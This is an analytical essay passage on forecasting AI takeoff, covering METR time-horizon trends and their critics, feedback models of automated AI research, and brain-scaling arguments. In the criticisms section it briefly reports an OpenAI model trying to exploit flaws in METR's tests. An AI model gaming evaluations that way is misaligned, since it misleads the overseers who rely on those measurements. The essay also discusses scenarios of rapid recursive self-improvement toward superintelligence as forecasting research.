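Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale means assuming that no threshold ahead is large enough to put new models far off the line. Many small thresholds, spread over different skills, can still add up to a smooth curve.

The record so far is consistent with that assumption. Horizons have grown from two seconds to about a working week, a factor of roughly 72,000, and no model has leapt far ahead of the trend. Greenblatt had thought horizons might suddenly rise to eight hours in 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training much larger models. He found somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

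The hominin analogy is still a reason to doubt that a smooth trend guarantees smooth progress in the future. Someone who had extended the growth of hominin brains would have predicted slightly larger brains, but not nuclear reactors. Those didn't require a break in the trend, because brain size was the wrong thing to measure. For AI, the equivalent risk is that METR's tasks barely test some important ability, which could then improve suddenly without much effect on the measured time horizon.

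A trend can also bend, meaning its growth rate changes without a jump. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies only two bends in the history of AI. The largest training runs began growing faster around 2010, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when developers introduced models that do more computation before answering. Alexander thinks this record mostly supports Cotra's bet on smooth progress, because she already knew about the first bend and had not tried to forecast time horizons.

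Either bend could make a forecast wrong, even though neither was a discontinuity. In two years, a horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every 210 days and 42-fold if it doubles every 135 days. A forecaster who missed the change would be wrong by a factor of nearly four, even if no single model's result had been surprising.

The acceleration that began in 2024 may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, links it to reinforcement learning. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computation, but not once it uses a large share. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026. The acceleration may also be less general than it appears. Epoch AI found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and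 developers have focused much of their training.

### Growth that keeps getting faster

The shape of a growth curve can reintroduce a threshold even if the curve has no jumps. The table shows how many months an AI with an eight-hour horizon would need to reach longer horizons under three assumptions about growth. It uses the same numbers of hours for a working week, month and year as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend in the ordinary way.

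| Horizon | Doublings needed | Months, at seven per doubling | Months, at four per doubling | Months, if the first doubling takes four and each later one takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 2.3 | 16 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 31 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8 | 56 | 32 | 23 |
| Unlimited | – | Never | Never | 40 |

In the last column, the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, the next 3.24, and so on. After n doublings, 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months have passed. This total approaches 40 as n grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. By that point, the AI would have at least an even chance of completing any task of the kind METR measures, however long it takes a person.

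The two faster curves reach a working week less than three weeks apart, a gap far too small to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's, but they separate later. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the AI reaches a working month after 16 months and an unlimited horizon after 80. If each takes 15% less, it reaches them after about 14 and 27 months. So forecasters who nearly agree about next year can disagree by more than four years about when the horizon becomes unlimited, because current data barely constrain how quickly the doublings shorten.

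The best-known forecast with a curve of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In an accompanying forecast, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic justified the curve partly by METR's finding that horizons had recently been growing faster. They also argued that, for a person, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They admitted that this might not be true of AIs, which had so far been relatively better at short tasks.

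This argument relies on people's general ability to handle long tasks, but not on how that ability evolved. Like the hominin analogy, it assumes that a learner can acquire a set of general skills that works for tasks of almost any length. That is plausible for planning and noticing mistakes, but less clear for remembering what happened weeks ago, which people do without effort and an AI with fixed parameters has to do by keeping notes.

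Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers are going to build an AI like that by some date, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. This is another argument for such a curve, and it does not depend on what people find easy. It seems right, but growth could remain exponential for years first.

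Measurements in 2025 did not favour the *AI 2027* curve. METR fitted several curves to its data up to March, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In August GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, whereas the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of the year, as a commenter noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Doubling times have since shortened from about 135 days to about 110, as a curve like the one in *AI 2027* requires. But those two figures come from different sets of tasks, and a single increase in the growth rate around 2024 could explain much of the overall change.

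Forecasting takeoff from any of these curves also requires an estimate of the horizon AI would need before it seriously began improving itself. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the AI Futures team guessed between a few weeks and a few months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an AI that starts at one working week would reach a horizon of three weeks after about six months, and one of three months after about 13 months. However, Alexander warns that the horizon needed in practice might correspond to a very different number on METR's graph.

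### Criticisms of the time horizon

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People in the industry share the graph constantly, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers, so its weaknesses have attracted a lot of attention.

Many of the human times are estimates. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and most of the times in the November suite are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this. If the times are wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version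 of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the latest rate of growth, horizons increase by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

This defence does not cover errors that vary with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's strongest testers had worked on the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and recent progress too slow. Kwa and colleagues found a possible example of such an error in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, where the doubling time was only about 70 days. They suspected that the estimates of human time were too low for the easiest problems. The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR switched to its January suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165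 days to 131.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor always represents the same gain for an AI. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated the AIs' abilities without converting them into human time, the results almost matched METR's after rescaling, so the similar difficulty of the 2-to-30-minute tasks has not distorted the overall trend by much.

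However, difficulty might level off again among longer tasks. If tasks of a week, a month and a year are about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability would extend the horizon from a week to a year. This would be a threshold effect, and Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about people amounts to predicting something like it. If difficulty instead rises more steeply beyond a week, the horizon could stall while ability keeps improving. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern found in shorter tasks will continue.

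A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs. Horizons at 80% doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 for those at 50%, so a stricter standard mostly delays the same trend. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the delay at two doublings, which took 14 months at the rate then and would take about seven now. METR expects a similar trend at 99%, but does not have enough suitable tasks to check.

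The results also depend on METR's analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to only about a month of progress. METR noted that such modelling choices matter more as models approach the limit of the tasks. Cheating can have a larger effect: when METR (2026) tested an OpenAI model in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests.

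The most important criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues found that AIs did worse on the messier tasks in their suite but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggested that progress on messy tasks lags behind but follows the same trend. The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, AIs had to design new tests for METR, whose staff did not consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out as "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. AI is therefore improving at this kind of judgement, but there are too few such tasks to fit a growth rate.

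*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from METR's graph were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Estimates from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as the horizon at either company.

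Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to each task, as newly hired contractors would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the companies' figures are based on the time their own experienced staff would need, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold.

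If the gap stays at 33-fold, the horizon on real work follows the same trend about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the latest rate. Naam also found that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A few months of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend. But if the gap keeps widening, METR's line overestimates how fast the horizon on real work grows, and a forecast based on it would predict a takeoff that is too fast as well as too early.

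## Models in which AI research speeds itself up

Anyone who extrapolates from past AI progress assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing as before. That could stop being true once AI systems do much of the research, because better AI would speed up the work that produces better AI. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff now usually cite this feedback loop as the cause.

Yudkowsky also expected feedback, but he imagined an AI redesigning its own mind. In the newer models, thousands of AI copies work more like a research department. They suggest changes to training methods, test them and build the next AI, which then does the same work better. No single change has to be dramatic. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) contrast their evidence from recent machine learning with Yudkowsky's, which came from chess programs, human evolution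 and economic growth.

### The feedback equation

The simplest of these models hold computing power fixed and ask how fast software improves. "Software" covers everything except extra computation that makes AI better, including algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. The standard equation comes from economists' models of growth:

dS/dt = a × S^(1−β) × R^λ

Here S is the level of software, R is the research effort spent on it, and a is a constant. λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast. β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort.

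While people do the research, research effort R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, better software increases R, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI or smarter ones. If R is proportional to S, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

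| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | The 21st doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | A quarter as long |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | The same |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | Four times as long |

If each doubling took 7% less time than the last, infinitely many would fit into about 15 times the time taken by the first, so software would have to reach some limit before then. Like k in Fermi's reactor, r has a critical value of 1. Values slightly above and below 1 eventually lead to very different results, but the difference builds up slowly. After five doublings, the next one takes only twice as long in the slower case as in the faster one.

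Yudkowsky had used the growth of hominin brains to argue about much the same question of whether one improvement in a mind makes the next easier or harder. The advantage of r is that researchers can try to estimate it from records of AI research.

### Estimates of r

r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Eth and Davidson used it in a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research non-profit, to argue that fully automated AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power. Davidson and Houlden, also for Forethought, then tried to estimate how fast and how far this acceleration would go.

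They started with Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then adjusted this figure five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes better models possible, not just cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
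| Computation for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger machines to adapt their methods to | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up some of the easier improvements by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting figure only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The most important adjustment is the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, which is based on small machine-learning experiments that suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested about 2.5. Without the doubling, the other adjustments would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down after automation. Davidson and Houlden separately checked the result by counting only efficiency gains and got an r between 1 and 2. But that check leaves out the downward adjustments for fixed computing power, so it is weaker support than it seems.

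Epoch's figures for other kinds of software also vary, from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for general problem solvers. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

### How much progress Forethought expects

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 copies of an equally able AI, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but the same number of chips.

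Research also needs experiments, so the expanded model makes R a combination of labour and computation, each accounting for half of progress. Doubling labour alone then multiplies R by only about 1.4. Including labour's share, α, also reduces r to αλ/β. With the central values of 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

With these values, making researchers 30 times faster speeds up software progress 5.5-fold, and having 30 times as many speeds it up another 2.8-fold, or about 15-fold altogether. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates of the total equivalent to a tenfold speed-up, but their estimates for each source of the gain were together equivalent to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of eightfold, with a range of 2 to 32.

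They estimate a probability of about 60% that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined progress from software and computation at recent rates. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress in a single year means six years of software progress.

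Most of the progress in the likelier result would occur without feedback. If an eightfold speed-up lasted for a year, it would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. In the median case, r falls to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. By then, according to the paper's formula, the pace is less than a third higher than it was just after the initial eightfold jump. The speed-up therefore comes mainly from the sudden arrival of so much extra labour. Feedback matters much more for the chance of ten years of progress in one, which requires both a high r and a distant limit.

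The sudden arrival of full automation is an artificial assumption. Weaker AI will already have sped up research and made some of the easier improvements, so the last step to full automation may add less. When Davidson and Houlden spread the speed-up over five years, the probability of making three years of progress in one year stayed about the same, but the probability of making ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. This version starts with less advanced software, so they gave it a higher r and a more distant limit, and they attribute the increase to those changes.

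### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the research behind the takeoff in *AI 2027*, rely less on r. They set out a series of milestones and estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without help from AI or more computation. Then they divide each estimate by how much AI would speed up the work.

The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but 30 times faster and in large numbers. A superhuman researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best person. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between a superintelligent researcher and the best human researcher at an AI company is twice the gap between that best researcher and the typical one.

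| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software progress | Time people would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5-fold | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman researcher | July 2027 | 25-fold | 19 years |
| Superintelligent researcher | November 2027 | 250-fold | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | 2,000-fold | – |

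People would need about 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one. A constant 25-fold speed-up would cut that to about nine months, but the speed-up grows towards 250-fold along the way, which shortens the stage to between three and four months. The whole takeoff lasts about a year, although the 80% interval for its end runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

The forecast implies an r of about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that by the time AI matches a typical researcher at a leading company, the field will have done ten years' worth of research at 2025's pace. They guess that people would need another five years to make it match the best researcher there. Going from 10 to 15 years of research is about 0.6 of a doubling, and they expect that improvement in AI to make progress about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about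 4. If people needed ten more years instead of five, r would be 2.3. So this r comes from a guess about how long people would take, and it counts doublings in the speed of progress rather than in software itself.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's estimate is too low because doubling r does not give enough weight to entirely new abilities. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. If new algorithms bring abilities that old ones could not reach with any amount of computation, measurements of efficiency will miss much of their value. The objection is reasonable, but it does not show how much larger r should be. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the median in *AI 2027*.

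### Whether experiments would limit the pace

The strongest reason to expect a smaller speed-up is that AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, and adding researchers does not add chips to run them on. This limit is fairly mild in Davidson and Houlden's equation, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of computation.

Suppose instead that every project takes a week of thinking and a week of waiting for results. If the thinking becomes 900 times faster, each project still takes just over a week, so research goes slightly less than twice as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, the same increase in labour makes research 30 times as fast, before any loss from duplicated work. They call their assumption that labour can substitute for computation important, but little direct evidence supports it, since no laboratory has ever had 900 times as much labour with the same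 chips.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 once forecasters account for the need for experiments and data. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett expect any acceleration to end before software becomes ten times as efficient. They also doubt that AI research is a special case, because it requires a wide range of abilities, so AI might take over much ordinary work before it can do research unaided.

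Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a faster laboratory would run its experiments differently. It could use all its chips for the most promising project, catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop failing experiments early. It could also choose more informative experiments. If an AI picked experiments from which it learned three times as much, research would go three times as fast even though each experiment took as long as before.

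Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate the effect of scarce chips by asking six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computation. The median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since research at leading companies uses more computation, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computation. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the computation for each hour of thought, so progress would be 30 times 22%, or about seven times as fast. They then raised the figure to about 25 to account for the extra copies and greater skill of a superhuman researcher.

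Multiplying the individual gains together gave a 417-fold speed-up, which the researchers thought was too high. The surveys gave a lower, more believable estimate, but they asked respondents to imagine conditions that none of them had worked in.

### The AI Futures model and research taste

In December 2025 the same group replaced its timeline and takeoff forecasts with a single model (AI Futures, 2025). The model bases takeoff on research taste, meaning the ability to choose a direction, pick good experiments and learn from the results. In the model, once AI can do all the coding, a company has more code than it can test on its chips, so further progress depends mainly on testing the right ideas.

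The condition for acceleration is similar to the condition on r. Better software improves the AI's taste but also makes new ideas harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling in the speed of research takes less time than the last. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median inputs for the new model, each takes 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone does not produce an explosion. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

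A takeoff can still be fairly quick in the other 62%, because the model also lets computing power grow. The model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall estimates, mainly because the model leaves out faster chip production and the chance that AI will find research that needs fewer experiments. His adjustments change the three-year figure by as much as changes to many of the measured inputs could.

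The new model's forecast for the superhuman coder was also about three to five years later than the old one's. Part of the reason was that the old timeline model mistakenly assumed that if AI doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast, which would mean β had no effect in the feedback equation. With a positive β, a one-off doubling of effort speeds up progress at first, but the speedup fades as improvements get harder to find. Correcting this mistake and assuming smaller gains from early AI helpers account for about two years of the difference.

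Newer evidence has reversed some of that delay. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. It defines automated coding as the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier again. In the model, earlier automated coding tends to go with a faster takeoff, but it does not guarantee one.

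### What the models take from human biology

None of these models depends on the speed of human evolution to predict whether research accelerates. But forecasters still refer to the human brain when they consider how much better than people AI could become.

Davidson and Houlden use human learning to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become. They assume that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while learning over 30 years, much like Cotra's lifetime anchor before her upward adjustment. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, it is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, though they allow for a gap of two to six. They also list reasons why AI might learn even more efficiently than people.

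| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| More time on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best features of different people | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
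| Better communication between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

Multiplied together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduced the top figure to 10, partly because some of them may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can automate research.

Some of this reasoning draws on evolution. Davidson and Houlden call evolution a blind search that does not always find the best solution, citing a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it began. They also suggest that animals do not live long enough to give their brains enough data. They treat these failures as a reason to expect a lot of room above human ability, whereas in the hominin analogy, evolution's quick success with humans is a reason to expect sudden progress in AI.

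The largest gain comes from applying the Chinchilla rule for language models to a brain with 10^14 synapses. Davidson and Houlden count one piece of data per second, or about 10^9 in 30 years, which is far less than the rule calls for. But a second of sight and sound might count as much more than one piece of data, and a brain may follow a different rule. The estimate of the limit therefore depends on much the same uncertain comparisons between brains and computers as Cotra's anchors. The estimate matters less for the forecast of three years of progress in one year than for the forecast of ten, because three years of progress can occur without coming near most of these limits.

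Kokotajlo and Lifland use differences between people instead. They asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how fast a company would make progress if all its staff were as good as its best person, compared with one whose staff were all typical. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, including a factor of 3.25 from research taste. The superintelligent researcher is above the best person by twice the gap between a typical person and the best, so its taste adds a factor of about ten (3.25 squared), raising the speed-up from 25-fold to 250-fold.

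Even a fairly large error in the survey would not change that stage much. If the factor for taste were 2 instead of 3.25 and everything else stayed the same, the speed-up would end at 100-fold, and the stage would take about five months instead of three and a half. The more serious assumption is that the pattern continues far beyond the best people. The AI Futures model makes a similar assumption, up to a ceiling. It gives the best of a thousand researchers about 3.7 times the taste of a typical one and extends the curve upwards from there. Davidson's rule for brain size and IQ also came from differences among people, and it gave a poor answer for chimpanzees.

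Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI could surpass the best people because the known range of human ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top. They add that AI designers could vary things that differ little between people, such as brain size and the basic learning algorithm. They mention chimpanzees only when defending the much larger, millionfold speed-up that the scenario reaches by 2035. They argue that human civilisation has made discoveries chimpanzees never could have made, so in some fields the speed-up over unaided people might as well be infinite. They say the scenario would be much the same if the speed-up stopped at 1,000-fold, so the one-year takeoff does not depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

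### Early evidence of a speed-up

By the end of 2025, many AI researchers said that AI was already speeding up their work. AI Futures thought it probably was, but that the size of the effect was unclear. Kokotajlo wanted a good study of how much AI speeds up programmers, repeated every six months. Forecasters could then extend the trend in the results to the point where every engineer works ten times as fast, instead of guessing which time horizon is long enough.

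AI could be contributing to research even if the overall rate of progress stays steady. If improvements get harder to find, as a positive β implies, a company needs more and more research effort to maintain that rate, and AI could be supplying some of that effort.

Researchers could not work out r from accelerating progress either. Staff and computing power are still growing, so progress could accelerate even with an r below 1. Each time AI takes over another part of the work, it also produces a one-off gain, which can look like the start of an explosion. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how the pace of progress changes after AI has taken over the work, excluding the effect of extra chips.

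Anthropic published some early evidence about research taste in August 2026, when it tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, and experts' preferences are an imperfect guide to which research will succeed. Still, if AI remains worse than people at judging research ideas, it could automate the coding well before it can choose the experiments, and people would still set the direction of research early in a takeoff.

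## Brain size, scaling and sudden thresholds

In models of automated research, feedback produces a fast takeoff, and the models rely little on evidence from human evolution. But forecasters still use a simpler argument from that evidence. The human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, so enlarging a mind without redesigning it can apparently lead to language and science. Some conclude that developers should keep enlarging their models, and others that making a model modestly larger could one day put a single AI far ahead of the rest.

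### Counting neurons

The best evidence that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. She and Roberto Lent developed a way to count the cells in a whole brain by dissolving the tissue into a liquid, counting the cell nuclei in small samples and multiplying up. Using this method, they found that the relation between brain size and number of neurons differs between groups of animals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because its neurons are also bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as large.

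Humans have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. That total is remarkable, but the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, Herculano-Houzel's group reports in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*. The ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, and it is higher in some other primates.

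Elephants show that the total number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has about 6 billion, compared with around 16 billion in the human cortex alone. The number of neurons in the cortex therefore looks like a better measure, but it was chosen partly because it ranks humans above elephants, so that ranking can't count as a successful prediction.

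The enlargement was also somewhat uneven. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who found that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex (the largest part of the cortex) in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. If the whole neocortex grew threefold, the prefrontal part grew more than fivefold and the rest about two and a half times. The prefrontal share is only about 10% in small primates, so part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may occur in any primate brain that grows larger. Even so, the uneven growth and the differences in wiring mean that "an enlarged primate brain" is a good approximation rather than an exact description.

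The neuron counts also bear on Yudkowsky's argument that hominin brains grew because better algorithms made extra brain tissue more useful. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that other great apes can't get enough energy from their food to support many more neurons, and that human ancestors overcame this limit, perhaps by cooking. If so, brains could have grown because more energy was available, without any improvement in algorithms. The two explanations are compatible, but brain growth alone does not show which mattered more.

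### The case for enlarging models

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that a simple neural network (NN) design, given enough computation and varied data, will develop increasingly sophisticated abilities. Gwern wrote that "More powerful NNs are 'just' scaled-up weak NNs", much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. The main evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability OpenAI had not designed into it.

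The biological comparison is only an illustration in this argument. The explanation comes from what a network has to learn to predict text. An untrained model needs eight bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about five bits, and learning words and spelling to three or four. People need about 0.7. The later improvements are small but require much more understanding. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, would lower a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character, which would hardly show on a graph.

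Gwern also describes how an ability could appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly. A small network may do best by memorising the sums it has seen. But there are 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, so at some point a general method for adding takes up less of the network than a list of answers. Training then favours the general method, and the network can add numbers it has never seen. The case for steadily enlarging networks is therefore compatible with sudden thresholds. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when GPT-3's abilities would appear.

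Some psychologists explain the human mind in a similar way. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that humans became able to process more information and share it among memory, attention and learning. They think this improved many abilities together, and that humans did not evolve a special faculty for language, say, or for understanding other people. Cantlon says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* that people have underestimated how far gradual, quantitative change can "yield big leaps in intelligence".

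Someone who expects AI to leap ahead could say the same thing. Living great apes and humans provide two points on a graph of ability against neurons, and any number of curves pass through two points. Ability might rise steadily, or stay almost flat up to 60 billion neurons and then shoot up. The species in between are extinct. Their skulls show how large their brains were, but archaeologists must judge their abilities mostly from stone tools. Those tools changed little for over a million years while brains kept growing, so the record offers little evidence that each increase in brain size brought a visible gain in ability.

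In a talk in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales. Most mammals lie close to one line, while hominins follow a steeper one. Sutskever argued that pretraining would run out of data because there is only one internet, and he took the steeper line as a precedent for finding a different kind of scaling.

The graph is a weak precedent, though. A steeper line means hominin brains grew faster than their bodies. If the brain grew fourfold while body weight doubled, for instance, brain mass rose with the square of body mass. The steeper line doesn't show that a given amount of brain did more, and the neuron counts suggest that hominin brain tissue was much like that of any other primate. AI models also have no body mass, so nothing in AI obviously corresponds to the horizontal axis.

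### Growth beyond human size

In forum comments, Steven Byrnes asked Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI: if tripling the number of neurons brought language, might tripling it again bring something just as important?

Cannell estimated that a human brain gets about ten times as much effective training computation as a chimpanzee's. The human brain is three times as large, its higher regions keep learning for about twice as long, and its design is slightly better. But he thought the extra computation mattered mainly because it led to language and so, as in Pope's account, to accumulated culture. The useful data available to each person therefore grow with the population. Even if they grew only with its square root, a population 10,000 times as large would give each person 100 times as much to learn from. The data available to each chimpanzee would stay the same regardless of their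 number.

Byrnes asked why nothing new should appear in minds larger than a human's. Cannell replied that such minds would gain new skills and more wisdom, but that another change as large as language would be very rare and would not follow automatically from enlarging a brain. He expected speed to be the greatest advantage of digital minds, and thought a developer with a fixed budget would do better to run a smaller model faster.

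Byrnes answered that a crowd of chimpanzees working together at enormous speed would still do far less science than one person. By the same reasoning, a model three times the size of a human brain might outdo a crowd of very fast human-sized ones. This is a good reason not to assume that speed can always replace size. But the chimpanzees fail because they can't build on one another's ideas, which human-sized minds can do. Cannell holds that a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and the example doesn't show that there is another threshold above the human one. There is no biological evidence on this, because no animal has a human-like brain with three times as many neurons in the cortex.

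### A missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will probably cross some kind of threshold, but in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* they admit to "flying blind" about where it is. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need an entirely different design and a decade of research. They say they can't tell because nobody knows what made the difference in humans. It could have been communication, abstract thought, something nobody has considered, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once.

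The mixture is the easiest of these to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a job requires nine abilities and fails if any of them fails. If eight work 99% of the time and the ninth works 5% of the time, the job succeeds less than 5% of the time. If the ninth improves to 95%, the job succeeds about 88% of the time. The system would seem to become competent all at once, although only one of its abilities had improved. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back in this way. They say there could be a dozen such candidates, and that the laboratory that supplied the last missing ability might pull away from the others as humans pulled away from other animals.

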